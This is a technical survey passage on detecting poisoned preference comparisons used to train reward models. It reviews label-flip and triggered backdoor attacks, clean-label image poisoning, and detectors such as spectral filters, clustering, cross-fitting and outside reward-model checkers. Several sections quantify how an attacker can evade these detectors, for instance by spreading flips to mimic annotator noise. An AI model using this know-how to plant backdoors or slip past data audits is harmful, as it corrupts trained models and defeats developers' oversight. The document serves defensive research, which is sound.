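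The assumption that poisoned comparisons are isolated conflicts with the assumption that they form a group. If an attacker plants 200 near-copies of one comparison, each has 199 close neighbours, and a method that looks for isolated points will rate them as more ordinary than the honest data. Scattered label flips form no group that clustering could find, but they aren't necessarily isolated either. In the experiments by Min and colleagues, distance scores detected biased labels little better than chance.

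### Spectral signatures need a concentrated group

The best-known success of outlier detection against backdoors comes from image classification. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used a standard dataset with ten classes of 5,000 images each. They took images from one class, drew a small coloured mark on each, and added them to another class, so that a network would learn to call any marked plane a bird. Their defence is the spectral method that Pathmanathan and colleagues later borrowed. In full, it works as follows:

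1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each class, take the network's internal representation of every image and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along $v$.
5. In each class, remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected. Then train a new network on the rest.

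They added 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of a class. In nine of the 16 settings in their main results, the filter removed all the poison, and in the worst setting it left 57 of 250 poisoned images. After retraining, the network misclassified marked images at most about one percentage point more often than a network trained without poison. The method assumes that the developer can guess roughly how much poison there is. It also discards many clean images, because it removes the same number from every class. If the developer expects at most 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

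The filter works because a trained network amplifies the mark. The researchers could not detect the poison when they applied the same statistics to raw pixels. In the network's representation, adding marked cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value, a measure of spread along the main direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest was then 1,031, close to the old maximum, so the poison had apparently created a new main direction and the old one had become the second.

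Tran and colleagues also proved when this has to work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share, $\Delta$ the distance between the average clean point and the average poisoned point, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The main direction then separates the groups, up to a small share of errors, if

$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The two averages must be about 11$\sigma$ apart with 5% poison and about 35$\sigma$ apart with 0.5%. The constant 6 is not tight, so the filter may work at smaller distances, but the required distance does grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The poison adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance in its own direction, so a tenth as much poison adds about a tenth as much variance, and some ordinary difference between examples is more likely to be the main direction.

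Comparisons are at a disadvantage here because they have no classes to sort by. The 250 poisoned images made up only about 0.5% of the whole dataset, the same share as in Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, but sorting by class first raised their share to 5%. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same sorting by label for models trained on program code. In preference data, every label means only that one response beat the other. A developer could sort by topic, but that doesn't help if the attacker has spread the poison evenly over topics.

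The length of the embeddings also limits how far the poison can stand out. Many text embeddings have a fixed length of 1, so two of them can be at most 2 apart. A group making up 0.5% of the data can therefore add at most 0.005 × 2² = 0.02 to the variance in any direction, and the total variance is at most 1. If differences in topic account for more than about 2% of the total in a single direction, which is plausible for a dataset of conversations, the poison may not stand out. Representations from inside a trained network have no such limit, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found no separation there either, even with 5% of comparisons poisoned.

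The method can work even when the honest data is varied. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets, and the filter still removed every poisoned car from it. But a class of cats and dogs is much less varied than a set of tens of thousands of prompts.

### Flips among near-identical responses

The broadest test of such defences on preference labels is *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024). Their attacker can only flip labels and wants a reward model to score one target response higher or lower than it deserves. The simplest version of the attack ranks comparisons by distance:

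1. To promote the target, measure how close the rejected response in each comparison is to it.
2. Flip the comparisons where it is closest, until the budget runs out.
3. To demote the target, do the same with the chosen responses.

"Close" can mean a small distance between embeddings or a small difference in score under a clean reward model. Wu and colleagues also tried a more elaborate attack that uses gradients to estimate how each flip would change the target's score. This attack uses the same kind of inverse Hessian as an influence score and required too much computation for language models.

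They measured success as the share of other responses that the target beats under the poisoned reward model. To make the task hard, they promoted the response that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoted the one it scored highest. On an open safety dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels (about 90) was enough to reach a success rate of nearly 100% in both directions. Accuracy on ordinary test comparisons barely changed.

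The attack also worked after reinforcement learning. With a randomly chosen target, a clean model gave the target response less than 1% of the time. The trained model gave it 93% of the time when the attackers had flipped 1% of the labels, and 99% of the time when they had flipped 5%. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor needed about 5% of the data to be poisoned to work after the same stage, but it had to work on every harmful request, whereas this attack promotes a single response.

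Other kinds of data were harder to attack. Wu and colleagues tested attacks on separate reward models for simulated robots, Atari games and Amazon product reviews. With 10% of the labels flipped, promotion succeeded about 90% of the time on one robot but only slightly more than half the time on the other two. In the Atari games, the best promotion attacks reached nearly 50% with 5% of labels flipped. On the reviews, the success rate was 60–70% with 1% of labels flipped and 100% with 5%.

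They then tested four defences. For text, the spectral filter embedded both responses, joined them with the chosen one first, and removed the points that stood out along the main direction. Meta-Sift, a 2023 method, is meant to select a clean subset of the data. The high-loss filter was the basic version, applied once after training. ALIBI adds random noise to every label, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true labels, which limits the effect of any single label without detecting poison.

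| Data | Spectral filter | High-loss filter | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, 0.3% flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped on two robots of three |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Some effect | Some effect, the most consistent |
| Product reviews | Little effect | Little effect | Clear effect |

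When 10% of the labels in the review data were flipped, ALIBI cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. Meta-Sift was too slow for the safety data because it has to train and test a model repeatedly. In the robot experiments, attacks that flipped 10% of labels were still fairly successful against all four defences.

Wu and colleagues ran the safety experiment only once because of its cost, and ran the experiments on other data five times. A repeat might give somewhat different numbers, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the attack's success rate stayed near 100% after every defence. The high-loss filter even had an advantage that no real developer would have, since it was set to remove 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped. On the safety data, though, this meant removing only about 135 comparisons.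 If 13% of the honest labels were wrong, as in the sample that Min and colleagues checked, the filter would have to find the 90 flips among about 3,900 honest mistakes while removing only those 135 comparisons.

Wu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to repetition in the safety data. The data cover a limited set of prompts and responses, so many comparisons contain nearly the same response, and an attacker can flip a whole group of them. This repetition also helps explain why the defences failed.

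Suppose near-copies of the target appear in 100 comparisons, always against similar opponents, and lose every time under the honest labels. The attacker flips 90 of those labels. An outlier test on the text would find nothing unusual, because every word comes from the original dataset. A nearest-neighbour test would place the flipped comparisons in a dense group, where about nine in ten of each one's closest neighbours are also flipped. Even a test that checks whether similar comparisons have matching labels, like the one by Pan and colleagues, would treat the flipped labels as correct.

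Filtering by loss makes the same mistake. A reward model that can't distinguish the copies fits the data best when it gives the target a 90% chance of winning. The loss is then 0.11 on each of the 90 flipped labels and 2.30 on each of the 10 honest ones, so the filter would delete the honest labels first.

Adding noise to the labels doesn't help much either. If we reverse a quarter of these 100 labels at random, as a crude version of ALIBI would, the attacker's side still wins about 70 to 30. ALIBI probably did better elsewhere because fewer comparisons were nearly identical, so each label the attacker flipped would have had less support from the others.

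Another person's opinion of the same pair would expose these flips. Wu and colleagues recommend having many people label each pair, taking the majority vote, and limiting each annotator to a small fraction of the data. The project behind their safety dataset collected about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators. If each did an equal share, four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of the data.

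### Clean-label images

Some attackers don't flip any labels, so a detector has to rely on traces in the content. Duan and colleagues report the fullest detection results for such an attack, which used faint pixel changes to tie good-looking pictures to a hidden concept. To hide strawberries, for example, they took a picture of a bowl of fruit without any and changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, so that a frozen image encoder would represent it much like a picture of strawberries. A reward model built on that encoder then treats the picture as if it showed strawberries.

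The six detectors tested each had a threshold set on held-out clean comparisons. Four looked for outliers in the encoder's features, using either the chosen image's features alone or the chosen image's features minus the rejected image's. The other two used a reward model trained only on clean data, and flagged comparisons in which the chosen image had a low score or a small margin over the rejected one.

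| What the detector examined | Method | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen image | Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Chosen image | Isolation forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Chosen minus rejected | Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Chosen minus rejected | Isolation forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
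| Reward of chosen image | Z-score | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward margin | Z-score | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The detector with the best AUROC, 0.808, caught only 6.4% of the poison at a 1% false-positive rate. It would have caught about twice as much if the scores of poisoned and clean comparisons had followed bell curves of equal width. At the same rates, a developer with 212 poisoned comparisons among 42,537 would catch about 14 of them and get about 423 false alarms.

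Even the 0.808 may overstate how well the method detects poisoning. Duan and colleagues suspect that the detector partly recognised which generator had made the images. The poisoned images came from Flux.1, and the clean ones came from 18 other generators. The drop to 0.529 when the detector used the difference between the two images is consistent with this explanation. The attacker generated both images in a poisoned pair, so subtracting one from the other would remove much of what they had in common, including any traces of the generator. But it would also remove their shared subject, which could also explain the drop.

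The isolation forests did worse than chance, rating poisoned images as more ordinary than clean ones. One possible reason is that the poisoned images lay close together, since they involved only six hidden concepts. Also, a picture that the encoder represents as strawberries is unusual only for its prompt, which none of the four outlier scores took into account. People were no better at spotting the changes. Duan and colleagues asked annotators to look for anomalies, and the annotators flagged only one of 120 altered pairs.

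These results are about images, where an attacker can change thousands of pixels slightly without anyone noticing. Text can't be adjusted as finely, so the numbers may not apply to comparisons of chatbot answers.

A newer attack may be even harder for outlier tests to detect. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) targets models that answer questions about pictures. In one task, a poisoned comparison shows a green traffic light and asks for its colour, with "green" correctly chosen over "red". The attackers altered the pixels so that the gradient from this comparison resembles the gradient that would teach the model to call red lights green. The altered picture therefore doesn't have to resemble a red light in any encoder.

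With 2% of the data poisoned, the trained model called red lights green in 98% of test pictures and still recognised green lights 97% of the time. Openly flipping labels worked about equally well, at 98.5%. Copying the features of another image, as Duan and colleagues did, succeeded only 2.2% of the time. The attacked model had written the responses in the poisoned comparisons, so their wording would not stand out either.

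### Where clustering works

Clustering can find poison almost perfectly if every poisoned example contains the same text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, studied this case in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate one response per prompt. They planted backdoors in two Chinese–English translation datasets and one question-and-answer dataset. The triggers were rare words, combinations of interjections such as "well" and "oh", or a particular sentence structure. The poisoned responses combined a fixed phrase, such as "Get out of my way!", with otherwise normal text.

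Their method, RFTC, examines only the responses, not the triggers, and has two stages. The first compares each response with the output of a small reference model. For translation, the reference model had 78 million parameters, about one ninetieth as many as the model they wanted to protect. They split each response into sentences and calculated the share of two-word sequences in each sentence that also appeared in the reference translation. They flagged the example as suspicious if the share was below 10% in any sentence.

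The second stage converts the suspicious responses into TF-IDF vectors, which give a word more weight the more often it appears in a response and the fewer responses contain it. It then groups the vectors with k-means. Responses that share a planted phrase form tight clusters, while clean responses form a loose one because they cover many topics. The method keeps the loosest cluster and deletes the others.

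RFTC detected between 95.9% and 99.8% of the poisoned examples across the three datasets and three kinds of trigger, with a false-positive rate of 0.0%. The triggers worked 80–99% of the time without a defence, and never worked after filtering and retraining.

Both stages were needed when poison was rare. The next table gives the range across the three kinds of trigger, on 10,000 examples from one of the translation datasets.

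| Poisoned share | Clustering alone: detection rate | Clustering alone: false positives | Both stages: detection rate | Both stages: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68–99.7% | 23–44% | 65–99% | 0.0% |
| 2% | 33–98.5% | 0.0% | 98–99% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 98–99% | 0.0% | 97–98% | 0.0% |

The first stage alone flagged essentially all of the poison and about 15% of the clean examples. That raises the poisoned share from 1% to about 6% before clustering begins, within the range where clustering alone works well. A reference model with only 2 million parameters flagged 30% of the clean examples, which makes the first stage less useful. One with 610 million parameters flagged 14%, so using a large model adds little.

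Chen and colleagues also ran the method on data without poison, where it deleted 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the three datasets. It can make this mistake because it keeps only the loosest cluster and deletes all the others as poisoned. A deletion is therefore not evidence of an attack, and a developer would have to read the deleted responses to see whether they share a strange phrase.

In a comparison with RFTC, GraCeFul, which clusters gradients instead of words, caught between 34% and 100% of the poison. Its false-positive rates were 2–4% on translation and 17–21% on question answering. So gradients can also reveal a repeated output, though less reliably than words. Pathmanathan and colleagues found gradient clusters in preference data, but these contained only a handful of poisoned comparisons.

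Comparisons offer much less of this structure. The poisoned responses in Rando and Tramèr's attack share no phrase. They answer different harmful requests, and the honest part of the dataset is full of similar answers. The repeated text, "SUDO", is in the prompt, where a developer could find it by counting words, without clustering. An ordinary sentence, like the one Fu and colleagues used as a trigger, would be harder to single out because honest prompts also contain many ordinary sentences.

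RFTC's first stage would also work poorly. Correct translations of a sentence usually share many word sequences, but good answers to a request for advice may share very few. The filter would then flag most of the dataset, and poisoned examples would be barely more common among the flagged examples than overall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that judging answers to open-ended tasks remains an unsolved problem for their method.

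The attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues comes closest to the case that RFTC handles. Their planted answers all mention one target, such as Coca Cola, and a surge in mentions of a brand would be easy to see in a dataset that otherwise rarely mentions it. But a language model wrote each answer to suit its prompt, so the answers may have little in common beyond the name. Repetition alone is also weak evidence, because the safety data that Wu and colleagues attacked was full of near-identical responses before anyone flipped a label.

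## Can a reward model that never saw the data expose bad labels?

Tests for unusual text tend to miss flipped labels because the fault is a mismatch between text and label. Checking for that mismatch requires a separate model that has not learned the attacker's trigger. Such a model rejects most flipped labels, but it also rejects roughly a quarter of the unflipped ones, and its scores don't separate the two groups.

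After training on the poisoned data, the two-feature reward model has weights of −2 and 5. A model trained on clean data would have weights of −2 and 0, because nothing in that data would train it to give the trigger any weight.

| Comparison | Features | Loss, poisoned model | Loss, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no trigger | (−1, 0) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Correct label, prompt happens to contain the trigger | (−1, −1) | 3.05 | 0.13 |
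| Honest mistake, no trigger | (+1, 0) | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Poison with trigger | (+1, +1) | 0.05 | 2.13 |

Under the clean model, the poisoned comparison goes from the lowest loss in the table to the highest, 2.13. The loss of the honest comparison that happens to contain the trigger falls, so a developer who filters with the clean model would no longer delete it. But a comparison mislabeled by honest mistake also has a loss of 2.13, because a model that ignores the trigger can't distinguish a poisoned comparison from any other comparison with the wrong label.

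A developer can check the labels with a separate model in three ways: train a reward model on part of the suspect data and score the rest, use a reward model that someone else trained, or ask a general language model which response is better.

### Cross-fitting

The first method, cross-fitting, needs no outside data:

1. Divide the comparisons at random into, say, five parts, called folds.
2. Train a reward model on four of them.
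3. Score the comparisons in the fifth.
4. Repeat until every comparison has a score from a model that did not train on it.

A model can't memorise a label it never saw, so scattered flips keep their high loss however long training lasts. Random errors in the other folds do limited damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on Anthropic's data with up to half of the labels swapped at random. The average margin fell by half when 16% of labels were swapped for one model and 33% for a larger one.

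A trigger is different, because random folds spread it evenly. If 212 poisons fall into five folds, each model trains on about 170 of them, still 0.5% of its data. Rando and Tramèr's experiment shows roughly what would happen next, since they scored held-out comparisons with reward models trained on that share of poison. Their poisoned 7-billion-parameter model ranked the harmless reply first in only 42.5% of triggered comparisons, so it would reject about that share of poisoned labels. Their clean model would reject 73.3%. Applied to all 42,537 comparisons, the two work out as follows:

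| Scoring model | Honest labels rejected | Poisoned labels rejected | Comparisons flagged | Poisons among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on folds with 0.5% poison | 25.5% | 42.5% | 10,883 | 90 | 0.8% |
| Trained on clean data | 26.9% | 73.3% | 11,541 | 155 | 1.3% |

Picking comparisons at random would give a precision of 0.5%, so cross-fitting adds very little here.

Cross-fitting may not help much even with random errors. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared it with ordinary training on image and tabular data and found that it did not consistently detect more wrong labels. The most reliable method used a single training run and averaged the model's probabilities over all epochs. Cross-fitting probably did no better because each model learns from less data and because scores from different models are not quite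 on the same scale.

A developer who knows who labelled each comparison can put all of one annotator's work in the same fold instead of assigning folds at random. If a single annotator supplied the poison, the trigger is absent from the other folds, so models trained on them score that annotator's comparisons as a clean model would. This fails if several annotators collude, or if whoever republished the dataset spread the poisoned comparisons across many annotators' names.

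### Borrowing a reward model

An external reward model needs no training and has usually not seen the poisoned comparisons, but it has also not learned the annotators' standards. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used one to score five public datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm*. On the four general datasets, it gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of comparisons. It agreed with the labels more often on the fifth, which contains programming answers, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to recognise than a slightly worse explanation.

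*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) corrects labels during DPO. The method subtracts a running average from each comparison's margin and divides the result by a running standard deviation to get $z$. It then splits a total weight of 1 among three possibilities: the label is right, the label is flipped, or the two responses are about equally good.

$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto \pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto \pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto \pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau'}$$

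The $\pi$ terms are starting weights, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ set how sharply the weights change with the margin. If the starting weights are equal and both $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are 1, a comparison whose margin is one standard deviation below average gets a flip weight of 0.79, and one whose margin is one standard deviation above average gets 0.11.

These margins come from the model being trained, so the flip weight is closer to training loss than to a separate model's score, and it would fail if the model learned the trigger. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random, the flip weight averaged 0.473 on flipped comparisons and 0.197 on the others, with an AUROC of 0.731.

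Cho and colleagues also used an independent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score both responses in 8,000 held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with labels derived from GPT-4's ratings. They added no flips to these comparisons. The model's scores contradicted 22.9% of the labels. The flip weight predicted those disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779, slightly better than it had predicted the artificial flips. The two AUROCs come from different data, but they suggest that the flip weight picks up any label that conflicts with a model's scores, whatever the cause. The researchers warn against reading it as an audit of the dataset.

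Suppose a developer with Rando and Tramèr's 42,537 comparisons borrows a reward model that disagrees with honest labels at this rate, and reads every comparison where the model disagrees with the label. The model would disagree with 9,692 of the 42,325 honest labels. It disagrees with a flipped label whenever it would have agreed with the original, which for random flips is 77.1% of the time, so it would flag 163 of the 212 poisoned labels. The developer would have 9,855 comparisons to read, and one in 60 would be poisoned. At two minutes each, that would take about 330 hours. Reading at random would turn up one poisoned comparison in 200, so the outside model makes the search a little over three times as efficient.

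Flagging only the strongest disagreements shortens the list. A flip reverses the sign of the margin, so an outside model's agreement with honest labels determines how well it can detect random flips. If its margins follow a bell curve and it agrees with a share $a$ of honest labels, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(a)\big), \qquad \text{detection rate at 1\% false positives} = \Phi\big(2\,\Phi^{-1}(a) - 2.33\big)$$

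At 77% agreement, this gives an AUROC of 0.85 and a detection rate of 20%. The developer would read about 465 comparisons and find 42 poisons. The real figures are probably lower, because honest mistakes on clear-cut comparisons fall at the same end of the ranking as the poisons. A stronger reward model wouldn't move those mistakes elsewhere in the ranking, since it would also score them as more clearly wrong.

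### Ten models trained on the same labels

An influential early version of the idea used no outside model at all. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, giving each the data in a different random order. If $m_{i,k}$ is the margin of comparison $i$ under model $k$, they computed

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} m_{i,k}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big(m_{i,k}-\hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

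The mean across the ten models, used as a measure of preference strength, was below zero for about 25% of the training comparisons, although all ten had trained on those labels. The spread was smallest in the middle of the ranking by mean and grew towards both ends.

They ranked a validation set by the mean and had GPT-4 label the same comparisons to check what the mean measured. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels among the 500 lowest-ranked comparisons, 54.4% among those with a mean near zero, and 95.6% among the 500 highest-ranked.

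They then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and models trained on either of the next two learned almost nothing. When they flipped the labels in the weakest 20% and trained again, performance clearly improved. Many of those labels were therefore wrong, at least judged by a validation set that GPT-4 had cleaned.

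Blatant flips would stand out in such a ranking. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one supplies it. The average margin is 9.16. If the labels were flipped, models that had not trained on the flipped pair would give it −9.16, far below the −5.86 of the comparison Wang and colleagues present as a typical wrong label. Triggered poison in the training data would be harder to detect, because all ten models would learn the trigger, so the mean would be positive and the spread could well be small. Shuffling the data shows how much a score depends on the order of training, but it can't reveal an error that the models learn in any order.

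### Committees and language-model judges

Several outside models should do better than one if they make different mistakes. If six reward models each rejected 22.9% of honest labels independently, all six would reject only about six of 42,325 honest labels. They would all reject 45 of the 212 poisons, for a precision of nearly 90%.

In practice the models' mistakes overlap, and many of their rejections are not mistakes. A committee filters out errors peculiar to one model, but it still flags honest labels that are wrong. If 13% of the honest labels are wrong, six good models will all reject most of those 5,500.

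*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) is the largest comparison of such methods, covering 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. One method took a majority vote of six public reward models, another averaged the margins of eight models trained on the dataset itself, and a third used GPT-4o as a judge. Removing the comparisons whose labels most of the six public models contradicted led to the highest average reward on all four datasets.

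This is good evidence that the vote finds data not worth training on, but Yeh and Li acknowledge that it does not measure detection. Without known errors, they could not compute a detection rate or a false-positive rate. When they read 50 rejected comparisons from one dataset, many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to list product descriptions with no products supplied. The labels on such comparisons are close to arbitrary, so a vote against them is not evidence of an attack.

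GPT-4o and the committee differed mostly on pairs whose responses were about equally good or equally bad. When both responses were harmful, GPT-4o still had to pick one, and its choice matched the label about half the time, while the committee tended to split. Such pairs are common in harmlessness data.

A judge's verdict can also depend on the order in which it sees the two responses. *LLMAdBench* (2026) gave eight language-model judges the same comparisons twice, reversing the order the second time. On average, 31% of the verdicts were inconsistent, and the rate was 24% for the most consistent judge. These comparisons concerned advertising in chatbot answers, where differences may be subtle. Randomising the order, as Yeh and Li did, stops a judge from systematically favouring one side but leaves each verdict noisy. Asking in both orders and ignoring contradictory verdicts is safer but takes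 twice as many queries.

Asking a model to judge the same comparison repeatedly also gives a rough measure of its confidence. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 of Anthropic's comparisons 12 times each, and sorted them by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for fewer than 40% of the comparisons and matched the human label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it gave the same answer every time for more than half and matched the label 83% of the time. It therefore disagreed with 17% of the labels even where the choice should be easiest. A current model would surely make fewer errors than GPT-4, but it would still contradict an annotator who made a mistake or had different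 tastes.

### When the checker shares the fault

It is hard to guarantee that a reward model never saw the data, because many public reward models were trained on mixtures of the same few public datasets. If the poison was in a public dataset before it reached the developer, a borrowed reward model may have learned the trigger too, and its scores would then agree with the poisoned labels.

The checker may itself contain a backdoor. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) warns that attackers could distribute compromised reward models through public repositories, and shows how a single meaningless token can reverse a model's ranking. *BadJudge* (2025) examines the same threat in language-model judges. In tests on pairs of responses, an attacker with full access and a rare word as the trigger succeeded 95% of the time, up from 22.5% before the attack. But the judge's accuracy on clean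 pairs fell from 79% to 54%, which a developer would notice at once. With less access, or with a trigger based on style or sentence structure, the success rate never exceeded about 31%. An attacker would also have to use the same trigger in the judge and the dataset, so a developer who picks the checker after receiving the data is fairly safe from this attack.

Shared biases are a more likely problem. In the experiments with swapped labels, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. A reward model that had learned nothing about quality still tended to score longer responses higher. A checker with that bias will favor the same responses as an attacker who rewards length. The attack on answer length by Wang, Wu and colleagues is even harder to catch, because it flipped labels only where the two responses were close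 in quality.

Annotators who honestly hold minority views fare worse than such an attacker. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, reread part of Anthropic's data and examined why their own annotators disagreed on some comparisons. They attributed 28% of these disagreements to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds, such as how bad a piece of unhelpful advice had to be. About 6% had other causes, including mistakes. A reward model trained on majority choices will therefore reject many labels that a thoughtful person would defend.

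Clean-label poison is hard for the checker to catch because the labels are correct. Any competent judge would endorse the labels in Jian and Yang's traffic-light attack, and detectors based on a clean reward model caught little of the poison in the image attack by Duan and colleagues. Filtering can even raise the poisoned share slightly. If a developer deletes the 22.9% of honest labels that the checker rejects and keeps all the poison, a poisoned share of 0.5% rises to 0.65%.

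Few researchers have tested outside checkers on deliberately poisoned comparisons. Apart from that image experiment, Min and colleagues compared two language-model judges with influence scores on biased labels, and the judges did worse. The small DPO test by Wu and colleagues in *BenchDoor* provides weak evidence for outside checkers. Its two models would have rejected over 90% of the poison if used as checkers before training. But the poison consisted of hostile answers about AI, which are unusually easy to reject, and the test doesn't report a false-positive rate. No one appears to have directly tested an outside reward model on triggered text comparisons with realistic noise.

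### What the rejected labels have in common

A single poisoned comparison looks like an honest mistake to a developer. A group of poisoned comparisons may not, because they share a source and a trigger, while honest mistakes are more scattered. Simple arithmetic suggests that examining comparisons in groups could matter more than having a better checker.

Suppose one annotator labelled 4% of the 42,537 comparisons, about 1,700, and planted all 212 poisons. An outside model that rejects 22.9% of honest labels would reject 29.7% of this annotator's. Chance alone would move an annotator's rate by about one percentage point, so the gap of nearly seven would stand out. Some honest annotators would stand out too, because real annotators differ in taste and in the prompts they receive. Even so, checking 20 people is far less work than reading 9,855 comparisons.

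The same approach works for phrases. Suppose the trigger is "What do you think?" and 1% of honest prompts, about 423, also contain it. The outside model would reject the labels on 97 of these and on 163 of the poisoned comparisons, or 41% of all comparisons containing the phrase. A developer could compute this rate for every common phrase and read the comparisons containing the phrases with the highest rates. A rare word such as "SUDO" would stand out even more, since nearly every comparison containing it would be poisoned.

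A third approach compares the outside model with a cross-fitted one. In the two-feature example, only the poison has a high loss under the clean model and a low loss under the poisoned model. If the outside model rejects a label and the cross-fitted model accepts it, other comparisons in the dataset must support that label, because the cross-fitted model was not trained on it. In Rando and Tramèr's results, the clean 7-billion-parameter model accepted 26.7% of poisoned labels and the poisoned one accepted 57.5%, so at least 30.8% of the poisons would show this pattern even with 0.5% of the data poisoned. The number of honest comparisons that would also show it is unknown. Any convention that the annotators followed and the outside model never learned, such as a project's own rules about refusals, would produce the same pattern.

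## What can an attacker achieve by imitating ordinary annotator noise?

Every detector so far depends on some difference between poisoned comparisons and honest ones. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and chooses poisons to evade it, can try to remove that difference by imitating the thousands of honest mistakes already in the data. Perfect imitation defeats any method that scores comparisons one at a time, but it also limits the harm, because poisons that match honest mistakes in every respect do no more damage than the same number of extra mistakes. Attackers do better when their poisons differ from honest mistakes in a way nobody checks for. Several experiments from 2026 changed a model's behaviour with training data that looked ordinary item by item.

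### What no score can do

Let $z$ stand for everything a detector measures about a comparison, such as its text, label, margin or embedding. Let $P$ be the distribution of $z$ among honest mistakes and $Q$ its distribution among poisons. A detector flags a comparison when $z$ falls in some set $A$, so it flags a share $P(A)$ of the honest mistakes and $Q(A)$ of the poisons. If $Q = P$, these shares are equal for every $A$. Neither a stronger model nor a different threshold then helps tell poisons from mistakes, and the AUROC for that task is 0.5.

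An imperfect imitation gives the detector a little room. For every $A$,

$$Q(A) - P(A) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z) - Q(z)|$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. At a distance of 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of the honest mistakes can flag at most 11% of the poisons. With Rando and Tramèr's 212 poisons and about 5,500 honest mistakes, it would flag at most 23 poisons along with about 55 honest mistakes.

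An attacker's flipped labels need to resemble honest mistakes only in what the detector measures. If the attacker flips labels on comparisons that contain "SUDO", the scores from a clean reward model can be the same as for ordinary mistakes, while a simple word count can still expose the flips.

The same inequality also limits how well an attacker can hide the poisoning of a whole dataset. Let $P$ now be the distribution of clean datasets and $Q$ that of poisoned ones. A trained model depends only on its data, the training procedure and chance, so the probability that it learns a given behaviour can differ between $P$ and $Q$ by at most the distance between them. Suppose an attack plants its behaviour 95% of the time, and clean data produce that behaviour 1% of the time. Then the distance is at least 0.94. A developer could train a model on the dataset and check for the behaviour, which would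 catch 95% of poisoned datasets with a 1% false-positive rate. A developer who doesn't know the behaviour or the trigger can't run this test, so a successful attacker relies more on that ignorance than on making each comparison look like ordinary noise.

### How far ten flips go

Suppose a dataset has 200 comparisons on one topic, each with a better and a worse response, and honest annotators choose the worse one 13% of the time. The expected number of mistakes is 26, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.13 \times 0.87} \approx 4.8$. A reward model that treats the 200 comparisons alike fits them best when the gap between the better and the worse response is $\log(0.87/0.13) = 1.90$. If an attacker flips $k$ of the correct labels, the gap becomes

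$$\log\frac{174-k}{26+k}$$

| Extra flips | Wrong labels | Fitted gap | Standard deviations above 26 | Clean topics with more mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 1.90 | 0 | just under half |
| 10 | 36 | 1.52 | 2.1 | about 18 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 46 | 1.21 | 4.2 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| 40 | 66 | 0.71 | 8.4 | practically none |
| 74 | 100 | 0 | 15.6 | practically none |

Ten flipped labels in a topic can look like ordinary annotator error. A dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's would hold about 213 such topics, and about four clean ones would have more than 36 mistakes by chance.

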